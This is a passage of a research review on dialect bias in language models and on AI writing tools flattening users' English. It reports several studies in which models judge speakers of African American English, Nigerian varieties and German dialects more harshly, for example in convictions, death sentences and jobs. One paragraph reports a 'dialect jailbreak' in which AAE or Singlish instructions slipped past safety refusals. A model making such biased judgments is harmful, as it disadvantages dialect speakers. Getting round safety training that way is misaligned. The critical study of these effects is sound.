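Nonnative writers face a related problem, because their requests may be harder to follow as well as different in grammar. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English that varied in the quality of its content, organization, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and a language model graded the replies.

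The models did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. But when a request was poorly organized or had a narrow vocabulary, the reply tended to be weaker in the same way. A request that scored one point higher out of four on one aspect got a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

Some of this effect comes from missing information and has little to do with fluency. The researchers produced requests with the lowest level of content by telling the translating model to make the ideas vague. A vague request leaves out information needed for a good answer, so it would get a worse reply in any variety of English.

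The results for grammar are less consistent. Better grammar was associated with slightly better replies in the main analysis, but with slightly worse ones when the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Spelling and punctuation had one of the larger effects on quality, even though Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than organization and vocabulary. The study's evidence that models penalize nonstandard grammar is therefore weaker than its evidence that clear, detailed requests get better answers.

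### Hedges, tag questions and gender

The phrasing of a request can also affect the reply when everything is in standard English. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) of Johns Hopkins University studied features that earlier research had found more common in women's language. These included hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("don't you think?"), adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I".

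GPT-4 rewrote each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways, one with more of these features and one more direct. For a sailing instructor's cover letter, the first version began by asking whether "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the letter, while the second just asked for one. Four older models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2, then answered both versions.

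Replies to the more direct requests tended to be a little more formal and complex. The table gives GPT-4's results. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and pronouns. The reading level is the US school grade a text suits.

| Measure of the reply | Women-associated wording | Men-associated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
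| Formality, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Reading level, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Reading level, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are statistically significant but small, at less than half a school grade in reading level. An employer would be unlikely to notice them in a single letter. The paper also describes the replies to women-associated wording as shorter, but this was clear only for GPT-4's emails and did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with names added. A plainer letter is not necessarily worse. In a partial check, GPT-4 judged which of two letters came from the more competent writer. It chose the letter from the direct request in 25 pairs, chose the other letter in 11, and called 67 a tie.

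In the repeated experiment, the models had to sign each letter with a name common among women or among men. The name made no significant difference to the replies, but the wording still did. A man who hedges would therefore get the same treatment as a woman who does, and any disadvantage to women depends on how much more often they hedge in requests to chatbots.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models did more than mirror the request, because a request's formality explained at most 8% of the variation in the formality of the replies. But that variation includes every difference between emails, such as whether one is to a professor or a friend. Mirroring could therefore explain the whole average gap between the two sets of replies but only a small part of the total variation. In the emails, the two sets of requests differed by about 15 points in formality and the replies by 3, as would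 happen if the model reproduced about a fifth of any difference in the requests' formality.

The rewritten requests probably exaggerate the effect as well. Email requests with women-associated wording contained nine hedges on average, whereas only about 5% of sentences in the real requests contained any. Raters scored these versions 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. Someone who writes "maybe" once would presumably see a much smaller change in the reply, if any.

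## What models infer about a person from their dialect

Speakers' ratings of ChatGPT's replies show how they perceived the replies, but are only indirect evidence of which traits a model associates with the person it is answering. Sociolinguists have measured such associations in people since the 1960s, and researchers have adapted their method for models.

### From recordings to word probabilities

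In a *matched guise* experiment, listeners hear the same content in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers. Often one person records both versions, so a difference in the ratings can't be due to the message or the person. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues replaced the listeners with language models and the recordings with tweets in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

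One AAE tweet in their collection opens "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and explains that the dreams "be feelin too real". In the SAE version, "I be" becomes "I am" and "be feelin" becomes "feel". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompt never mentions race. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

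| Next word | After the AAE version | After the SAE version | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | ln 1.2 = 0.18 |
| intelligent | 0.0040 | 0.0050 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |

An adjective's association score is the average of this log ratio over all n pairs of tweets:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ ln [P(x | AAE version) / P(x | SAE version)]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAE. The score measures how much the dialect changes the adjective's probability, not how likely the model is to write it. In the invented example, "lazy" has a positive score, although "intelligent" is still more than three times as probable after the AAE tweet.

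Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs, plus a sample of AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated content. They tested 12 models: four sizes each of GPT-2 and T5, two of RoBERTa, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans were given a list of traits and chose the five that best described an ethnic group. Three of the adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with AAE were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which participants had also chosen for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations matched the participants' choices less closely with each later study, and hardly more than chance for the one from 2012.

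When the prompt named race instead of using dialect, GPT-3.5's top adjectives for Black people were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic", whereas for AAE speakers they were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". Hofmann and colleagues call the first set overt stereotypes and the second covert stereotypes. To see whether post-training had caused the difference between them, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the top five adjectives, from −2 to 2.

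| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Black" | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal article omits the minus sign from the first figure, but the negative value in the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), fits the reported significance test better. Feedback seems to have trained the model to describe a named group favorably without changing its associations with the group's dialect. However, the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in other ways.

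Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, but the comparison is loose. People were given the name of a race and picked the traits that best described it. The models' adjectives were ranked by the ratio of their probability after AAE tweets to their probability after SAE tweets, so an adjective can rank first even if it is improbable after both. People's ratings of the same tweets would be a better benchmark.

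The researchers then had the models predict outcomes instead of adjectives. In the criminal cases, the only evidence was a tweet unrelated to any crime.

| Outcome | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Judged to have a low IQ | 67.0% | 60.3% |

GPT-4's gap between dialects was wider than average for convictions (49.8% for AAE speakers against 35.3%) and close to average for death sentences (10.5% against 6.2%). Two smaller models, the base versions of RoBERTa and T5, instead chose the death penalty less often for AAE speakers.

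The researchers also measured how strongly the models associated 84 occupations with AAE. The association was weakest for jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and strongest for jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and comedy. Across the models, an occupation's association with AAE accounted for 19% of the variation in its prestige. The researchers report that this trend held for every model, but in GPT-3.5 the association accounted for only 2% of the variation, which could easily be chance. They left GPT-4 out of this analysis because OpenAI did not give access to all the probabilities. The evidence on job prestige therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which were already several years old.

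### Informality, spelling and topic

The two versions of a tweet differ in more than dialect. The AAE tweet about bad dreams, for example, has "cus" for "because", a spelling that people use in many varieties of English. The pairs appear to be the same crowdworkers' rewrites that Harvey and colleagues examined. They found that the rewrites changed register as well as dialect, and that some of the AAE originals had more swearing. A model that associates swearing with rudeness would rate the writers of those tweets as ruder even if it had no prejudice against AAE.

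The topic of the AAE tweets is easier to rule out as the cause. Agreement with the 1933 stereotypes was higher for pairs matched in meaning (0.38) than for unrelated tweets (0.28). If topic explained the effect, it should have been smaller in the matched pairs.

To test the other explanations, Hofmann and colleagues defined *stereotype strength* as the average association score of the 1933 adjectives minus the average score of the other adjectives. A value of zero means that a text does not make the stereotyped adjectives more probable relative to the others.

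| Text tested | SAE text for comparison | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | Rewritten tweets | 0.097 |
| Rewritten tweets with random errors | Rewritten tweets | 0.048 |
| "she be drinking" | "she's usually drinking" | 0.111 |
| "she finna help" | "she's gonna help" | 0.070 |
| The same with "fixin to", a Southern form | "she's gonna help" | 0.033 |
| "she sing" | "she sings" | 0.013 |
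| "he am going" | "he is going" | −0.005 |

With natural logarithms, a strength of 0.097 means that AAE made the stereotyped adjectives about 10% more probable relative to the others (e^0.097 ≈ 1.10).

The single-feature tests are the best evidence that dialect matters. "He am going" is ungrammatical in both varieties and had no effect, so the models were not simply reacting to bad grammar. "Gonna" is informal too, so informality is unlikely to explain the result for "finna". In a separate test, stories that a program converted into AAE evoked the stereotypes about twice as strongly as Appalachian versions (0.029 against 0.015), while Indian English had no clear effect.

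The test with random errors is less reassuring, because those errors produced half the effect of real AAE overall and about two-thirds of it in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The researchers suggest that random edits sometimes create AAE features by accident, for example by deleting "is". But the program changed only a quarter of the words, and half of those changes affected single characters. If it was equally likely to insert, delete or replace a word, it deleted any given "is" only about 4% of the time. A good part of the effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa was probably a reaction to untidy text.

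Hofmann and colleagues ran most of these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They showed that GPT-3.5 reacted more strongly to sentences with several AAE features than to sentences with one, but they did not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on typing errors or other dialects.

### Race or prestige

AAE and SAE differ in both their speakers' race and their social standing, so comparing the two cannot show which difference a model is responding to. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added two Nigerian varieties to the comparison to separate race from social standing. Their paper won a best paper award at the AIES conference in October 2026, according to *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), an interview with both researchers.

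One study compared Standard American English (SAE), African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Educated Nigerians and the national news use Nigerian Standard English. If models penalize varieties that they associate with Black speakers, Nigerian Standard English should do badly, along with AAE and Pidgin. If they penalize low-prestige varieties, it should do better than AAE and Pidgin.

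Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the experiment. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties, and gave them to ten open-weight models. The models judged the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and the researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "unstable". They chose the three roles to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer, and chose housing partly because of telephone studies like Baugh's. The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

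The experiment produced over half a million scores, but this number overstates the amount of independent evidence because the scores all depend on 260 sets of sentences. With four varieties, ten models and three roles, those sets give 31,200 combinations, so each combination must have contributed about 16 scores. Orji says that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else", which is true only if the four versions also match in formality and in how conventional their spelling looks. That is hard to arrange for Nigerian Pidgin, which is mostly spoken and has no single agreed spelling.

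Agbeleoba, in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, reports that GPT-4 rated Nigerian English news copy less professional than standard English copy and called the Nigerian features errors. GPT-4 may therefore penalize an educated variety of English, but the test used only four texts.

German dialects provide a test in which race plays little part. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and surveys have found that other Germans tend to consider some of these speakers less educated, more careless and more temperamental, but also friendlier. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers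 then gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, a dialect text and its translation, attributed to "Writer A" and "Writer B".

In one task, the models assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. In the other, they wrote short profiles of both and made a recommendation, such as which writer should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype. On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for recommendations, so about 95% of its recommendations sent the dialect writer towards the job that needed less schooling.

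Some traits in the study are weaker evidence of prejudice than others. German dialect speakers are more common outside cities, so a model that guesses a dialect writer lives in the countryside may be making a reasonable inference. Recommending farm work to that writer is harder to defend. The models' adjectives also often contradicted the one flattering stereotype, that dialect speakers are friendly. Nine of the 14 clear results on friendliness associated dialect writers with unfriendliness, although the models' recommendations treated them as friendlier.

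Bui and colleagues also checked whether the models were reacting to irregular text rather than to dialect itself. They randomly altered about half the words in the standard German versions and found that, except on friendliness, every model reacted more strongly to real dialect than to the altered text. Since most speakers of both standard German and the dialects are white Germans, models can evidently associate a dialect with low education without any racial cue. This is consistent with the evidence that AAE attracts racial stereotypes in particular, but it means that a bias against AAE is not necessarily racial.

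Models may learn the stereotypes from text that dialect speakers did not write. In *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025), Holtermann said that models trained on web data could pick up what other people write about these speakers. Hofmann and colleagues mention "mock Ebonics", in which outsiders parody AAE. If so, adding more text by AAE speakers would help a model learn their grammar but would leave the parodies in the corpus.

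### Two texts side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed their models one tweet at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test whether direct comparison changes the result, as it might when an employer asks a model to rank candidates. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rated each tweet both alone and alongside the other version in its pair, using a scale of 1 to 5 for 12 traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

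The researchers measured the gap as the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the gap in articulateness was 0.59–0.69, while the gap in determination was below 0.2. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions, its gaps grew by 52% on average, and the number of traits with a gap above 0.5 rose from 8 to 11. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but comparison did not consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama.

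Two features of the design probably enlarge the effect. First, the models rated the tweets' content, not the people who wrote them, and the largest gaps were for traits such as articulation and sophistication, which partly describe how a text is written. A model that calls an informal tweet less sophisticated may only be describing its register. Second, the two versions had the same meaning, so a model rating both had little besides wording to distinguish them. Dialect might matter less for real job applicants, who also differ in experience and qualifications.

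To reduce this bias, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. The paper gives conflicting results for tweets rated alone. Its introduction lists intelligence, sophistication and articulation among the traits on which bias fell, but in its detailed results the gaps on all three grew. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Asking the model to be fair reduced the side-by-side bias and sometimes worked better than the training, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

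The goal of the training is equal scores, which suits a trait like intelligence better than formality. If one version really is more casual, a model that rates both as equally formal becomes less accurate without becoming fairer.

### Naming a group and sounding like one

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which tweets were in AAE and which were in SAE. These labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when tweets were rated side by side, but tended to reduce them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when tweets appeared alone. In German, Bui and colleagues found that naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in 88% of the recommendations where naming it and using it gave clearly different results.

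Both papers present this as the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found, but that study's labels named a race, while the later studies' labels named a way of speaking. Developers have put a lot of work into stopping models from saying unpleasant things about Black people, and probably much less into stopping them from saying the same about Bavarian or AAE. All three results would agree if models avoid saying such things about the groups that developers covered in training and rely on their other associations for the rest. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same tweets with a racial label, a dialect label or no label.

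In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man, while others gave the instruction in AAE, Singlish or SAE. The six versions of each prompt produced 26,628 responses across the two models.

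When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often, and their completions were less like the original Wikipedia text. When the instruction was in AAE or Singlish, the models almost never refused, and their completions were slightly more like the Wikipedia text than those for SAE instructions. These completions were also more negative about sensitive subjects, particularly politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets a request past the model's safety training.

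The wording of the prompts makes that conclusion doubtful. The researchers used only one instruction for each dialect, which they drafted with a language model and checked against linguistic descriptions. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which a speaker might consider a caricature. It also asked for help, which the plain SAE instruction did not, and the prompts that named a race also gave the user's job. Any of these differences could have affected the responses. The result for named identity is more convincing, because the prompts for Black and white users differed only in the word naming their race.

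### From probabilities to decisions

The conviction and death penalty figures are easy to misread as what the models would have answered. Hofmann and colleagues did not have the models write verdicts. They compared the probabilities of two words, such as "life" and "death", after correcting for how probable each word was when the prompt contained no tweet. The usual form of this correction divides one probability by the other. Here is an invented case:

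| Word | No tweet | With tweet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| life | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| death | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.20 |

The study would count this as a death sentence because "death" has the higher ratio, although "life" is still 6.5 times as probable. The correction makes sense for detecting whether dialect moves a model towards one outcome. But the 27.7% figure doesn't measure how often the models would have written "death", so it is not a sound basis for estimating how many defendants a deployed system would sentence to death.

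With greedy decoding, a small shift in probability can also have a large effect on decisions. If a model slightly preferred SAE, the AAE speaker would lose every time two applicants were otherwise equal. A slight preference can also produce a high German score, because the scores measure how consistently a model chose the stereotyped option, not how strongly it preferred it. GPT-5 Mini's perfect score for adjectives could therefore come from a strong association or from a weak but consistent one.

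Covert bias can appear in the text a model produces as well as in its probabilities. The German models, for example, stated their choices in writing. Abdullah's claim that covert bias lies only in the probabilities, and that ordinary tests of outputs will therefore miss it, is too general. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, also found differences in written answers. They gave 15 pairs of sentences to Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini and asked for adjectives, jobs and other judgments about each writer. The table shows how many of the 15 writers in each variety received each answer from Claude.

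| Claude Haiku 4.5's answer | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| "intelligent" | 14 | 7 |
| "lazy" | 3 | 10 |
| "dirty" | 1 | 8 |
| Software engineer, not janitor | 7 | 1 |
| Can be trusted with an important task | 4 | 3 |

Claude also suggested names such as Jamal and Tyrone for AAE writers only, so it associated the dialect with race. Phi-4 Mini recommended software engineering for 13 of the 15 writers in both varieties, and Llama recommended it for 14 in SAE and 12 in AAE. But both models described fewer AAE writers than SAE writers as trustworthy.

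Most of these gaps are uncertain because the test used only 15 pairs. Chance would produce a difference as large as Claude's on the job question about 4% of the time, and the researchers asked many questions, so some gaps of that size could be due to chance. Some pairs also differ in tone or content. "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", and a sentence about avoiding "fighting" became one about not wanting to "throw hands". Still, the test shows that a model from late 2025 would write such judgments when the question left it few other options.

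Instructions changed the answers a great deal. When the researchers told Claude to reason step by step about whether it was judging what people said or how they said it, it refused to assign adjectives or names. Similar instructions widened the gap for Llama, which rated 14 of the SAE writers and 2 of the AAE writers as trustworthy, compared with 11 and 7 before. Having each model criticize and revise its first answer narrowed the gap for all three models, although another language model assigned the bias scores used to measure it.

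*Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

None of these experiments tested a working product for hiring, renting or sentencing. Such a product would add its own instructions, other evidence about the person and perhaps a human reviewer, each of which could weaken or strengthen the effect of dialect. Many AAE speakers would write a job application in standard English, leaving little dialect to affect a screening program. The risk is greater where software processes social media posts, messages to a landlord or transcripts of speech. An audit could start with these uses by submitting the same application with messages that AAE speakers had written in AAE and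 in standard English, then comparing which versions lead to an interview or a viewing.

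## How AI writing tools change their users' English

A tenant who worries that a landlord will judge her English can ask a chatbot to rewrite her message. The landlord then receives a message in the chatbot's register under her name. Email programs and browsers also suggest the next few words as people type, so writers can adopt some of a model's English without asking for a rewrite.

### Autocomplete in India and the United States

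Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested AI writing suggestions on 60 Indian and 58 American participants who had each lived in only one country. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o offered 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, up to ten words whenever they paused. They could press Tab to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it.

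| Participants | Average time per task without suggestions | With suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| American | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

The difference between the two groups' savings could easily be due to chance, and if anything it favours the Indian participants. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater efficiency gains for Americans. That claim depends on a measure that divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.5 words per second, but one accepts three suggestions and the other accepts five, they score 0.17 and 0.10. Indian participants accepted more suggestions, so the measure would tend to give them lower scores even if each suggestion had helped them just as much.

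The evidence that the essays became more alike is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured the cosine similarity of essays on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them.

The researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided essays to find out which group's writing had shifted. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. The Indian participants' heavier use of the tool may explain part of this difference, since GPT-4o supplied 53% of their text and 42% of the Americans'.

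Essays can also score as more similar because people chose the same subject. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three essays by Indians who had suggestions and in none by those who didn't. But most people ignored the first suggestion, and the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was about the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24).

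The emails are better evidence of a change in style, because everyone was making the same request. A simple classifier correctly identified emails as Indian or American 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well", and emails that open with the same stock phrase are harder to tell apart. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

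Sounding like everyone else may matter less in an email about leave than in the essays about food and festivals. One participant who wrote without AI suggestions described biryani in the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had suggestions, praised its "rich flavors" and the way it melts in the mouth. The researchers chose these examples, which come from different people, so they illustrate the change but don't show how common it was.

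### What a "more professional" rewrite removes

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, studied full rewrites of 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. Of these texts, 951 were in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and the rest were in American English. They also listed 108 words and constructions as markers of the three non-American varieties. Five small open models each rewrote every text under three different instructions, producing 22,350 outputs.

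Their measure, the *identity erasure rate*, is the share of a text's markers that the rewrite removes:

erasure = (markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) / markers in the original

In one paper's example, an Indian email contains "Kindly do the needful & revert back", which has three markers of Indian English: "kindly", "do the needful" (do what is necessary) and "revert back" (reply). If the AI rewrite keeps only "revert back", the erasure rate (the share of markers removed) is (3 − 1) / 3, or 67%.

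The average over all outputs was 10.26%. When the instruction was to make the text more professional and grammatically correct, the averages for individual models ran from 3.5% for Qwen3 8B to 20.5% for Mistral 7B. But a direct count of markers under the same instruction gives a much higher figure:

| Kind of marker | Example of a change | Markers erased, all five models |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" to "Hello" | 708 of 990 (71.5%) |
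| Grammar | "discuss about" to "discuss" | 467 of 830 (56.3%) |
| Vocabulary | "revert back" to "respond" | 482 of 1,300 (37.1%) |
| All | | 1,657 of 3,120 (53.1%) |

The gap probably exists because most of the texts had no markers to lose. The collection contained only 624 markers, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none. Navneet and colleagues say they left such texts out of the average, but their sample sizes include them. If each of those texts counted as 0% erasure, the average would be far too low. The 53.1% is therefore a better estimate of how often these models remove a marker when someone asks for a more professional text.

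The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Qwen3 8B kept the most markers, but its rewrites were the least similar in meaning to the originals. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and if the researchers left that reasoning in the outputs, any markers it quoted from the original would have counted as kept.

Whether erasing a marker is a loss depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a more professional text is asking for a change of register. Many Singaporeans would leave "lah", a particle that softens or stresses a remark, out of a formal email, so deleting it fits the request. But "Respected sir" is already formal. Replacing it with "Hello" makes the email less deferential, which the writer did not request and an Indian manager might notice. In that case, the model has changed the variety of English when the user asked only for a change of register.

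Whether a replacement helps also depends on the reader. An American client may take "revert" to mean going back to an earlier state, so "respond" would prevent a misunderstanding, but a colleague in Mumbai would have understood the original. Without information about the recipient, a model cannot determine which version is better, and could reasonably ask the user who the recipient is.

Two further results suggest that some of the erasure goes beyond what users request. When the instruction mentioned only clarity and grammar, not a more professional tone, the average erasure rate fell by just 19%. When it also asked the model to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions, the rate fell by 29%. If the same reduction applies to the 53.1%, the models would still have removed more than a third of the markers despite an explicit request to keep them.

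No speakers of these varieties judged the rewrites. Researchers could usefully follow up by giving Indian office workers the original and rewritten versions of their own emails and asking which they would send to a manager in Delhi and which to a client in Chicago.

Rewriting also affects British English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify authors' native languages from their research abstracts, before and after language models rewrote them. For one set of older abstracts, the classifier recognized as few as 11% of the British texts after rewriting. It recognized more of the American texts than before, possibly because it was labelling more texts of every kind as American.

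### ChatGPT's favourite words in unscripted speech

People who send a chatbot's sentences have not necessarily adopted its vocabulary. Unscripted speech is a better test because the speakers have no text to copy. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in the vocabulary of podcast speakers. The July 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of audio from 824,634 episodes. The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and used a classifier trained on human ratings to remove conversations that sounded scripted.

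Researchers first identified the words ChatGPT overuses by having GPT models polish scientific abstracts and comparing the vocabulary before and after. "Delve" was among the most overused, probably because of post-training. The researchers then had to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, because simply comparing the years before and after its release would attribute any existing trend to ChatGPT.

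The *synthetic control method* estimates the missing figure from other words:

1. Set aside the words closest in meaning to "delve", because a rise in "delve" might reduce their use, and any words that GPT models strongly favour or avoid.
2. From the remaining words, choose the 100 whose use was most similar to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT.
3. Find the weighted average of those words that best reproduces the history of "delve". No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
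4. Apply the same weights after ChatGPT's release, and compare the result with how often people actually said "delve".

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that 60% of word A's frequency plus 40% of word B's closely matches the frequency of "delve" until November 2022. A year later, A appears in 1.0% of episodes and B in 1.5%, so the prediction for "delve" is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.2%. If "delve" actually appears in 1.73% of episodes, its frequency is 44% above the prediction.

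In science and technology podcasts, 44% was the real estimate. The increase was smaller elsewhere, and it didn't last.

| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with prediction, 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

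To check whether the first of these results could be due to chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, treating it as if ChatGPT favoured it. None departed as sharply from its prediction. The rise also extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 were used more than predicted, 13 of them clearly, and 8 were used less, 2 of them clearly.

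The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words and that nothing else increased the use of the words it favours at the same time. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates, so a long-running trend is an unlikely explanation. The researchers cannot tell from the podcasts how speakers picked up the words. Some may have used ChatGPT, and others may have read articles written with it or copied their guests.

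Speakers' use of "delve" later fell below the level predicted without ChatGPT, which is consistent with speakers avoiding the word. By 2024, many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models use it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their predicted levels.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's vocabulary. Participants played a guessing game in which a chatbot described pictures, consistently using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, compared with 23% if the chatbot had used the synonym. Only 15 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

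People also adopt each other's words in conversation, and the experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it does not show that chatbots are especially influential. It also measured the effect only minutes later. Chatbots are unusual because millions of people use the same model, so a word choice that would otherwise stay within a circle of friends can spread much further.

Both parts of the study concern single words, nearly all of them already acceptable in SEAE. A speaker can say "meticulous" more often and still use habitual "be" or "isn't it?". The study shows that a chatbot's vocabulary can spread into speech, but whether its grammar displaces that of other varieties is untested.

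### AI-written pages on the web

Written English is changing faster, partly because chatbots now write some of it. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them, and the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

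The 35% figure is less certain. According to Pew Research Center's account of the methods, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably mostly by mistake. That rate matters little for the overall 10% figure, but it is as high as the 2026 figure for .edu and .gov sites, so those sites may have almost no AI text, compared with about 9% of pages on .com sites.

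Bestvater and colleagues also counted features typical of chatbots in pages published after ChatGPT's release.

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashes of the long kind (em dashes) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas ("red, white, and blue") | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
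| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

These trends depend heavily on the starting point. Use of the typical words more than doubled when measured from the first half of 2023, but rose by only about a fifth when measured from the second half. The earliest figure probably comes from relatively few pages, since it covers only dated pages that were at most a few months old. Em dashes did not clearly increase until 2025.

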